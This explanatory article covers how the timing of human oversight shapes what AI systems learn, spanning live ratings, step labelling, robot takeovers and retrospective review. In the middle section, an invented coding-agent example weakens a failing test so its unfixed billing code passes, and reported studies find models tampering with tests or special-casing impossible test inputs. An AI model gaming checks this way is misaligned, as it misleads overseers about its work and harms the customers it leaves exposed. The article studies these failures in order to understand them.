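# Does the Timing of Human Oversight Change What an AI Learns?

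## The times at which a person can judge an AI's work

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. People rate a chatbot's answers, take the controls of a robot that is about to drop something, or approve a program's code. A person can judge the work while the AI is still doing it (mid-task feedback), or review the finished work or its record afterwards, usually with freedom to pause and reread (retrospective review). The same behaviour can get different labels in the two cases, because the evaluators know different things when they judge and can still affect different parts of the work.

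Developers turn to human judgment when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars in busy streets as examples where a suitable scoring rule is hard to specify. A rule that looks right can also fail during training if the system finds unwanted behaviour that scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. Human judgments often match the designers' aims more closely, but people also make mistakes, some of which depend on when they judge.

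### From a judgment to a training signal

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step the system, or agent, observes a situation (its state) and chooses an action. The policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. Actions earn rewards, which are numbers, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward of a trajectory, its return, rises on average:

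$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most of the rewards can be zero. For example, a chess program may get a single reward when the game ends, and the problem of working out which moves deserve credit for it is called credit assignment.

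A person could in principle supply every reward by hand, but Kaufmann and colleagues explain that this rarely works because someone would have to rate constantly, learning would stall while the agent waited for each rating, and people struggle to give consistent numbers to single actions. The usual solution is a reward model, a second network that learns from a limited number of human judgments to predict the score a person would give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score well on such a model or on human judgments directly.

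Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their reward model from comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a score to each moment of a clip, and the scores yield a predicted probability that the person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2:

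$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The $o$ and $a$ are what the agent observed and did at each moment. If the scores in clip 1 add up to 3 and those in clip 2 add up to 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 88%. If the person picks clip 2, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of that choice. People needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. But the formula uses only the total scores, so a single comparison doesn't show which moment made one clip better.

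A person can also show the system what to do instead. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, separates evaluative feedback (how well the robot performs) from corrective feedback (how to improve). *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the usual set-up for corrections, in which a robot attempts a task while a teacher watches and intervenes to change its motion by hand. The training method then assumes that the corrected trajectory is better than the robot's original one, but a clumsy or hurried correction breaks that assumption. Developers can treat the correction as a demonstration and train the policy to make the teacher's action more likely in each situation where the teacher acted. They can also treat it as a comparison in which the corrected movement is preferred,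 and use it to train a reward model.

### Four meanings of "timing"

The timing of a judgment covers at least four things: when the person judges relative to the action, how long they have to decide, what they have seen by then, and when the model changes as a result.

A person can judge an action before it happens, as when a coding agent asks permission to delete a file. The judgment can also come during the action, a moment later, at the end of the task, or months later, once the consequences are known. When a judgment comes doesn't determine how hurried or careful it is. Contractors in a study by Christiano and colleagues worked from recordings and still answered the average query in three to five seconds, while an agent that pauses for approval in the middle of a task can give its reviewer an afternoon to decide.

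A person who judges late may still not have seen the whole attempt. A contractor with a two-second clip had not seen what came before or after it, although both had already happened. Someone who watches a robot live has seen everything up to the present. Evaluators may also have material from outside the attempt, such as a model answer or a set of test results.

A person's judgments can also be timed relative to the agent's updates. Christiano and colleagues note that in some earlier methods, the agent learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback. In their own system, the policy gathered experience while people compared clips of it and the reward model was fitted to the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues make this independence a criterion for the work they survey, so the agent does not stop for feedback and the person need not always be present. *Socially Guided Intrinsic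 Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (2018) makes a related distinction for robots between the timing of a person's input within one attempt and its timing over the whole course of learning, where a teacher may step in at fixed intervals or only when the robot requests it.

Feedback to a language model can change its work immediately and the model itself much later. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba collected conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A reply such as "no, revert it" could redirect the assistant immediately because it became part of the text the model was working from, but it did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Another language model later read the conversations and turned the engineers' replies into 535,737 labels for the assistant's preceding work. Excluding the opening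 task descriptions, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The engineers tended to go straight to their next request when the work was good, so a fair number of the neutral labels probably reflect approval.

### Timing is separate from granularity

Granularity is how much of an attempt a judgment covers, whether one step, a series of steps, or the whole attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions. These include temporal granularity but not when the person judges, although the paper lists latency and response time among the things that affect feedback quality.

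The two ideas are easiest to confuse in process supervision, which means feedback on each step of the work, whereas outcome supervision means feedback on the final result only. In two influential studies of process supervision, most or all of the labelling began after the model had finished, although "feedback on each step" sounds like feedback given after each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and the model's complete solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that the step contained wrong information or that the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers then labelled all earlier steps "correct" and the marked step and all later steps "incorrect", so one mark at step 4 of a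 six-step solution produced six labels. They obtained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Each label records whether the work so far is sound, so a flawless calculation at step 5 still counts as incorrect if it builds on the error at step 4.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) happened to collect the same kind of label both while solutions were being written and after they were finished. In the first phase, labelers rated several candidate next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If all the candidates were bad, they could write a step themselves. This was slow, and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions first, and labelers labeled each one up to its first bad step. The first phase supplied only about 5% of the final dataset.

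In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 13.2% in the second, for which the researchers deliberately picked convincing solutions with wrong answers. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of timing. The labelers also knew the correct final answer, so a person judging step 2 of an unfinished solution already had information that an ordinary live observer lacks.

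Even careful definitions can blur the distinction between judging a step as it happens and judging it later. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) write in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that process supervision "provides step-wise rewards during trajectory collection". But they define the data as a list of states, actions and rewards, $(s_1,a_1,r_1,s_2,a_2,r_2,\dots)$, and a reward that someone fills in a week later occupies the same place in the list. The timing makes no difference to a theorem about a stored dataset, but it matters a good deal to how reliable $r_2$ is, because a person who has seen step 10 may judge step 2 differently.

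Kaufmann and colleagues point out that judging a long stretch of work gives the person more context but makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit or blame, and that judgments of single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to give. They cite a compromise by Guan and colleagues (2021), who asked people about single steps but grouped the questions from each episode so that people saw each step in context.

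The table places five common kinds of oversight in their typical form. Most have variants that would fill a cell differently.

| Kind of oversight | When the person judges | Time available | What the person has seen | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takeover | During the movement | Seconds or less | The attempt so far | Often after the attempt, from the stored correction |
| Live rating | Moments after an action | Seconds | The attempt so far | Often at once |
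| Chatbot comparison | When both answers are complete | Usually minutes | Both answers, but not the results of using them | Later, through a reward model |
| Step labelling | Usually when the solution is complete | Usually minutes | The steps, and often the right answer | Later, through a reward model |
| Code review | When the agent proposes a change | Minutes to days | The change and test results, sometimes the full log | Later, or never if nobody stores the verdict for training |

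### One coding task and three evaluators

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a billing program that overcharges some customers by a few cents. It reads the bug report (step 1), runs the tests and finds that one fails (step 2), and locates the rounding code (step 3). At step 4, it weakens the failing test instead of repairing the rounding. Previously only the exact price passed the test, but now any price within a euro of it does. Steps 5 to 9 are ordinary tidying and documentation. At step 10, the agent runs the tests again, all of them pass, and it hands in the work, even though the program still overcharges customers.

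A live observer sees step 4 as it happens. If the observer catches the problem, they give step 4 a negative label immediately. They may also stop the agent, in which case steps 5 to 10 never happen and there is no final result to judge. But the observer may let the edit pass, because it is one line long, programmers sometimes have good reasons to change a test, and nobody can tell at step 4 that the result at step 10 will depend on it. If the observer says nothing, a training method may treat the silence as agreement, a possibility that Metz and colleagues raise.

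Someone who checks only the result runs the tests as the agent left them, including the one it weakened, and gives the attempt a reward of 1. This is a false positive, the approval of work that is wrong. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, that reward strengthens every action in the trajectory, so it reinforces weakening the test as much as reading the bug report. Over many attempts, it can reinforce weakening the test more, because the agent also reads the bug report in attempts that fail but would weaken the test mainly in attempts that pass.

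A person who reads the full log later can see both the edit at step 4 and the pass at step 10. The labels then depend on both the reader and the labelling rule.

| Evaluator | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Steps 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live observer who notices and stops the agent | Approval or silence | Negative | Never happen |
| Live observer who misses the edit | Approval or silence | Approval or silence | Approval or silence |
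| Checker of the result | Positive, from the single final reward | Positive | Positive |
| Later reader, rule of Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Later reader, rule of Lightman and colleagues | Positive | Negative | No label |

The case is invented, but the Qwen Team found tampering with tests in 3.69% of a model's training attempts. Tampering did not reliably earn reward in that environment, which the team had already hardened against known shortcuts. Those attempts passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude models programming tasks whose visible tests no honest solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180. It left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the impossible test input as a special case, which someone checking the result would approve just as readily. Ghosh collected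 55 such cheats from three models, and the median cheat came at the model's fourth turn.

What a later reader can still change depends on when the model is updated. *The Verification Horizon* describes an automated monitor for a different shortcut, looking up leaked solutions. During training, the monitor read the full record of each attempt and lowered the reward when it found such a lookup. This judgment came after the behaviour but still changed what the policy learned from it. By the time a person opens the billing agent's log a month later, the model may have long since trained on the reward of 1.

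## Live ratings and the problem of which action they refer to

Someone rating a robot or a game-playing agent as it acts often has only two buttons, "good" and "bad", and can't point to a specific action the way a code reviewer can point to a line. The agent keeps going while the person decides which button to press, so it is usually doing something else by the time the rating arrives. Its developers therefore need a rule for guessing which earlier action the person meant. They also have to work out what "good" meant at that moment, since a trainer may praise a clumsy move while the agent is a beginner and criticise the same move ten minutes later.

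### Learning from two buttons

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described a method called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), on which much of the later work builds. They suppose that the trainer has a function $H(s,a)$ in mind, which gives the rating the trainer would award to action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate of it, $\hat H$. At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

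1. It adds up any key presses since the last step into one number, $h$.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with the rating that $\hat H$ predicted and adjusts $\hat H$ to make the error smaller.
3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, $\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$.

If the trainer doesn't press a key, $\hat H$ does not change, because they may have looked away or may have stopped rating once they were happy with the result.

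A TAMER agent is greedy in that it takes whichever action it predicts will get the best rating now, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would try to maximise the sum of all future ratings. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that a person who presses "good" has already thought about where the action leads. The agent learns quickly because it learns to predict ratings instead of tracing a distant reward back through a whole attempt, but it is only as far-sighted as its trainer. A greedy agent also relies on its trainer for exploration. If it favours a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing that action until the agent predicts a better rating for another one and tries it. This works less well when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

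Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. The best algorithms of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games to reach that level.

### Sharing one rating among several actions

Tetris made it easy to match ratings to actions because the agent placed less than one piece per second, slowly enough to leave little doubt about which placement a person was rating. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues describe how they applied any rating that arrived while the agent was placing one piece to the piece before it.

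A robot may choose a new action many times per second. For such cases, Knox and Stone spread each rating over the recent actions. They start from a probability density $f(x)$ for the delay between an action and the key press, and set it to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds because people can't react faster than that. If an action began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its credit is

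$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

This is the probability that the person was responding to that action, and the credits of all recent actions add up to 1.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They assumed that the person's reaction delays were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Each action in that window then gets $0.033/0.6$, or 5.5%, of the credit for a rating, and a single key press covers about 18 actions. If the person objected to just one of them, that action gets 5.5% of the blame and its neighbours get the rest. This does limited harm because a robot that is turning usually keeps turning for many steps, so the neighbours are often the same action. Over many ratings, the action the person objects to also keeps appearing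 in the window while its neighbours change. But the agent still needs more ratings than it would if each rating applied only to the intended action.

Developers can get the distribution of delays somewhat wrong as long as they don't ignore the delay. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) replaced the person with a program that rated an agent's moves in a small maze, up to two steps late. Adding the ratings to the ordinary reward helped the agent learn when they came immediately, but when they came late and the agent treated them as immediate, it did about as well as an agent with no ratings. The paper's own method allowed for a delay and still benefited from the late ratings, even though the researchers had deliberately given it the wrong delay distribution. However, the program always applied the same rule, which makes its ratings easier to learn from than a person's.

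People sometimes delay their ratings on purpose. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a deep neural network for $\hat H$ so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from the images on the screen. Their trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their live ratings were already judgments of a result and came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. One of Knox and Stone's example densities puts only about 1% of its weight on delays of more than two seconds, so most of the credit would go to the time when the ball was already rolling. An even spread from 0.2 to 4 seconds puts more than half its weight on those longer delays. Agents trained with the even spread scored higher, although the comparison involved only 17 trainers.

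Nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine finished with a higher score than their trainer. The reinforcement learning algorithms in the comparison, from 2015 and 2016, learned nothing useful in the same time.

Reaction time also matters when a person takes the controls instead of pressing a button. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) addresses this problem.

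### Good compared with what?

A rating can land on the right action and still be hard to interpret. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. People rated every step on a slider from −50 to +50, so there was no doubt about which step a rating referred to. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some avoided them by a detour, and some took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step:

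| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (took the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest permitted route) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The researchers had also told people beforehand how good their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect.

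MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a live rating resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in that situation:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return it expects if $\pi$ chooses the current action too. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, and the best action's advantage has shrunk to almost 0. A trainer who rates like this praises improvement, gives little feedback on what the agent already does reliably, and starts to criticise actions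 that used to earn praise.

The dog ratings fit this account only in part. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, the advantage is zero, yet people rated that step −18.3. They seem to have judged it partly against the dog's past behavior and partly against the best route. A live rating partly reflects the agent's progress, so anyone who reads it later needs to know how well the agent was doing at the time.

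MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method around this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH has no model of the trainer. Each rating changes the policy directly:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e+\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi_\theta(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $f$ is the rating and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The fraction is the change to the weights that makes an action more likely. To allow for reaction time, the method matches each rating to the action taken a fixed number of steps, $d$, earlier (6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, on the TurtleBot). The eligibility trace, $e$, is a running record of earlier actions that fades by a factor $\lambda$ at every step, so a rating also affects the actions before the one it mainly refers to.

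The trainer could choose how far back a rating reached. Ratings of +1 and −1 used $\lambda=0.95$, which halves an action's share of the rating about every half second. A rating of +4 used $\lambda=0.9999$, which takes almost four minutes to halve that share. Since the trainer taught each behaviour in under two minutes, a +4 could reward everything the robot had done in the session. In one case, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then gave a +4. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

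TAMER had trouble with the same robot. The trainer first used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the ball and cylinder were both present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. TAMER treats each rating as an example of the action's value, so a single weak "good" lowered an estimate that many rewards had built up. In COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely. The comparison favored COACH because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the strategies COACH was designed for.

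The original paper also stated that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can settle on worse behaviour, because it leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$ and so gives early and late steps equal weight. The paper proved that a corrected version converges, assuming the trainer rates consistently. The finding about people has lasted better than the algorithm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the finding as a reason to treat trainers' ratings as advantages instead of ordinary rewards.

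### Fifty trainers and a moving standard

Most early studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *GUIDE* (2024), recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks. The trainers hovered a mouse over a scale instead of pressing keys, which gave a rating at every step. After testing the delays on themselves, the researchers shifted all ratings earlier by a fixed amount, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games. They added the ratings to the reward from the game. After ten minutes the trainers left, and a model trained to imitate them supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

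In the maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent, success rates were up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm and no trainer. In bowling, having a trainer made little difference. GUIDE also beat an updated Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, but this doesn't show that hovering is better than pressing keys, because GUIDE's agents also learned from the game's reward, while Deep TAMER's learned from ratings alone. People with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in the chasing game. Zhang and colleagues think this is because these trainers' ratings matched the right actions more closely, which suggests that a fixed one-second shift suits some people better than others.

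Adding ratings to the reward brings back a risk that TAMER's greedy choice avoids. MacGlashan and colleagues note that agents trained to maximise ratings often fall into "positive reward cycles". For example, an agent praised for every step towards a treasure may collect more praise by going back and forth than by reaching it. In GUIDE's maze games, the agent also lost one point per step, which cancelled even the highest possible rating, so it could not gain by looping.

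In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings from these 50 trainers and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. They suspect that trainers rewarded exploration early in the session and later wanted the agent to head for its goal. Their plots can't test this because they show how each piece of behaviour was rated but not when, and simple inconsistency would look much the same.

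To solve this, they compare only ratings that a person gave close together. They take ten ratings from a five-second window and turn them into 45 pairs. The behaviour with the higher rating in each pair counts as preferred, but two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A reward model then learns from the pairs, much as Christiano and colleagues' model learned from clips.

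To see why this helps, suppose that a rating $f$ is the quality of the behaviour, $q$, minus what the trainer currently expects, $b$. Within a few seconds $b$ hardly changes, so it drops out of the difference:

$$f_A-f_B=(q_A-b)-(q_B-b)=q_A-q_B$$

A trainer might rate wandering +0.3 and a direct approach +0.6 in the first minute, but −0.5 and +0.1 in the ninth. A model trained on the raw scores would learn from data in which early wandering (+0.3) scores higher than a late direct approach (+0.1), even though the direct approach scores higher in each minute.

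With one trainer's data, the method beat models fitted to the raw scores when the trainer's ratings were good. It did better still when Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each person and combined the models' votes on every pair. In the harder games, the voting version also beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. But the subtraction works only if the trainer's standard moves up or down as a whole. If a trainer prefers exploring to a direct approach in the first minute but prefers the direct approach in the ninth, the comparisons contradict each other.

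### Why trainers go quiet

Trainers tend to give many ratings early in a session and few later on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes this pattern in several earlier TAMER studies and suggests that people may get tired of pressing buttons. If ratings are advantages, trainers may also stop because they have nothing left to comment on once the agent reliably does the right thing. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better.

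The reason a trainer stops giving feedback determines what the silence means. Silence suggests that the behaviour is fine if the trainer is satisfied, but it is no evidence either way if the trainer is tired or discouraged. In TAMER and COACH, silence changes nothing, so confusing the two cases loses only some information. A method that counted silence as approval would reinforce whatever the agent did after its trainer lost interest.

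Knox and colleagues ran two Tetris experiments that help to separate the explanations. In the first, 27 students knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording of an agent that was learning. The two groups rated equally often and their agents played equally well, and on both measures the data favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. The researchers had thought it most likely that the first group would cut back sharply once the agent played reasonably well. If people gave fewer ratings over time mainly as a way of teaching, those who thought that nobody was learning from them should have behaved differently. But the instructions told everyone to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, and people rated so often that there may have been little decline to explain.

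In the second experiment, the instructions were to press a key only if it felt necessary. For one group, the agent chose worse moves whenever the ratings became less frequent. Exhausted trainers should not have responded by rating more. Among all participants, the worse moves made no significant difference to how often people rated. Among those who had trained a reasonably good player, people whose agents chose worse moves rated more often than people whose agents always played their best, but that comparison involved ten people against sixteen and fell just short of statistical significance.

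This is weak evidence that some trainers choose to give less feedback and could still give more. Li and colleagues' earlier work also supports this, since trainers gave more feedback when the agent showed them how its performance compared with that of other people's agents. Fatigue may still play a part, because Knox and colleagues didn't measure it and a tired person can make an effort when something goes wrong. More ratings also didn't mean better learning. Across all participants, the agents that always played their best learned to clear more lines than the ones that misbehaved. Knox and colleagues suspect the bad moves produced ratings that helped the agent tell poor moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell good moves from the best.

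### Pausing, replaying and comparing clips

If an agent stops after every action, it is clear which action each rating refers to. But Knox and Stone warn that slowing a task down can change its character, and a helicopter can't stop in the air after each adjustment to wait for a rating. Pausing also doesn't fix the shifting standard, since the dog's trainers judged each step by what the dog had done before, even though they rated the steps separately.

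A person who can stop and rewind a recording could mark the exact moment something went wrong, so reaction time would no longer matter. The critics in the Tetris experiment couldn't do this because, like the teachers, they rated the game as it ran. Their results suggest that it makes little difference whether people believe they are teaching, but don't show what effect rewinding would have. The critics also watched the agent improve from the beginning, so they had the same reasons as the teachers to raise their standards. To prevent the agent's progress from affecting the ratings, researchers would have to show the attempts in random order or to people who had never seen the agent before.

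Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips, which deals with both problems. The judgment applies to whole clips, so reaction time doesn't matter, and the person judges both clips by the same standard. But the reward model has to infer which moments in the clips mattered.

The method also needs a supply of clips. Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues' method took about 10 million simulated steps. A 15-minute Bowling session is about 18,000 steps, and a physical robot can't run much faster. Ji and Chen avoid this problem by collecting live ratings and then turning them into comparisons, so the agent can still learn from its trainer in real time.

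A person who compares clips also gives up most of their control over what the agent practises next. The TurtleBot's trainer could lead the robot to the cylinder only because it had just learned to follow the ball and the trainer was there to see this.

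## What a robot learns when a person takes over

A person who takes over from a robot shows it what to do instead of just rating what it did, and developers can train the robot's policy on a recording of the person's actions. The recording starts only at the takeover, so when the person takes over determines which situations it covers.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

The simplest way to train on human actions is behaviour cloning. Someone performs the task, and the policy learns to choose the same action in each recorded situation. But skilled people rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. If a cloned driving policy drifts slightly to the left, the car reaches a position that no demonstration covers. The policy is more likely to make another mistake there, and the car drifts further.

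Suppose the policy makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and, in the worst case, does everything wrong from then until the attempt ends at step $T$. An error at step $t$ spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about 5 bad steps in an attempt of 100 steps and about 20 in an attempt of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the number of bad steps. If the policy instead got back on course within five steps of each error, the expected number would be about 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200.

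Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the expert's actions in the situations that the robot itself reaches. Their method is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the robot gathers experience in round $t$ with a mixture of the expert's policy $\pi^*$ and its own current policy $\hat\pi_t$:

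$$\pi_t=\beta_t\,\pi^*+(1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t$$

The expert then supplies the right action for every situation in the recording, including those where the robot did something else. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection. Ross and colleagues used this method to train one policy to steer in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and another to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. When a policy learns interactively in this way, its error grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically, as Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-OIL*.

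In DAgger, an expert labels each situation the robot encounters with the action it should take, but has little control over the robot. This suits a planning program better than a person, who may struggle to steer a car that mostly doesn't respond to the wheel. So in 2019, Kelly and colleagues introduced human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which a person watches the robot, takes full control whenever they think it's necessary, and gives it back when they are satisfied. The policy learns from the actions the person takes while in control.

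However, the person has to watch all the time. In robot-gated versions, the robot requests help when a warning signal crosses a threshold, for example when several copies of its policy disagree about what to do. The person can do other things between requests, but gets no request when the robot is confidently wrong.

### What a late takeover leaves out

If a driver grabs the wheel just before a self-driving car hits a tree, the car can learn from the recording how to avoid trees. It may not learn how to stay on the road, because it had already left the road when the recording began. Zhu, Meger and Dudek give this example in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They model a supervisor who takes over once the errors of the last $w$ steps add up to more than a threshold $\alpha$:

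$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

$c^*(s_i,a_i)$ is how bad the supervisor considers the robot's action at step $i$. A serious error can exceed the threshold immediately, while small ones have to accumulate. The threshold $\alpha$ is low for an attentive supervisor and higher for one who is distracted or has come to trust the robot to correct its own small mistakes.

To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid body with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4165 when takeovers came with little delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with long delay. Attempts also ended prematurely about three times as often with long delay as with little delay. The body is too hard for a person to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert and a formula decided when it took over. This let the researchers set the delay precisely,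 but the experiment doesn't cover other ways a tired or distracted person's corrections might get worse. The researchers also note that every method approaches the expert's performance on this task if it gets enough interventions, so the main effect of delay here is that the robot needs more of them.

A takeover is also evidence about the steps before it, since the person presumably objected to something the robot had just done. Spencer and colleagues used this in expert intervention learning (EIL), which treats the moments just before a takeover as bad and moments without one as good. It trains the policy both to copy the expert and to avoid the bad moments. Late takeovers cause the same credit assignment problem as late ratings, and EIL treats bad steps that never lead to a takeover as good.

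Zhu and colleagues' solution was to ask people how late they had been. After a takeover, the supervisor rated it on a four-point scale:

- 1: the car had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
- 2: it had made a significant mistake, for example one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
- 3: it was about to crash unless someone acted immediately.
- 4: it had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent it.

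These ratings let the researchers compare stretches of driving. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover rated 3, while stretch B, from a period when the supervisor's tolerance was 2, had no takeover. A must have accumulated more error than B. If the tolerance during B had been 4, the comparison would be inconclusive, because B might have been just as bad without provoking a takeover. The researchers use many such pairs to train a cost function that estimates how bad each action is, with the same formula Christiano and colleagues used to learn rewards from clips. A second training term trains the function to predict the size of random errors added to the expert's actions. The policy then learns to copy the expert where the expert acted and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere else, so it also gets guidance for the period before the takeover.

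The researchers tested this with people supervising simulated cars. On a four-lane highway, an attempt ended early if the car crashed or left the road.

| Training method | Average distance | Attempts that ended early |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| New method, using the lateness people were told to aim for | 706 | 58% |
| New method, using the lateness people reported | 928 | 34% |

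The last two rows differ only in the labels, so the retrospective ratings account for a substantial part of the gain. The ratings partly made up for late takeovers, and the supervisors could have given them after all the driving had ended. The new method also learned from unsupervised attempts, but it still reached a distance of 833 without that data. The cars trained with EIL were the fastest, but all their attempts ended early. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to EIL's assumption that driving without a takeover is good driving.

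The highway was the most favourable case, with more than 2,200 takeovers to learn from. At a roundabout, the new method completed 72% of attempts, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the two methods completed about the same share, although the new method's attempts ended early slightly less often. The supervisors' delays were partly artificial, because the researchers asked them to become more tolerant as the car improved. Some supervisors, however, reacted late without being asked.

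### What an early takeover wastes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TimelyDAgger* that taking over as early as possible is wasteful, even if late takeovers teach less. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place. They changed the object's position so that the robot could still open the drawer but needed help with the grasp. An expert program took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the attempt. They then trained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions. Success rose from 42% when the expert took over immediately to 78% when it took over at step 80.

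The two studies measure lateness from different points, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues measure it from the robot's mistakes, while Zhao and colleagues measure it from the start of the attempt. Step 80 is late by Zhao and colleagues' measure, but the robot may not have done anything wrong by then.

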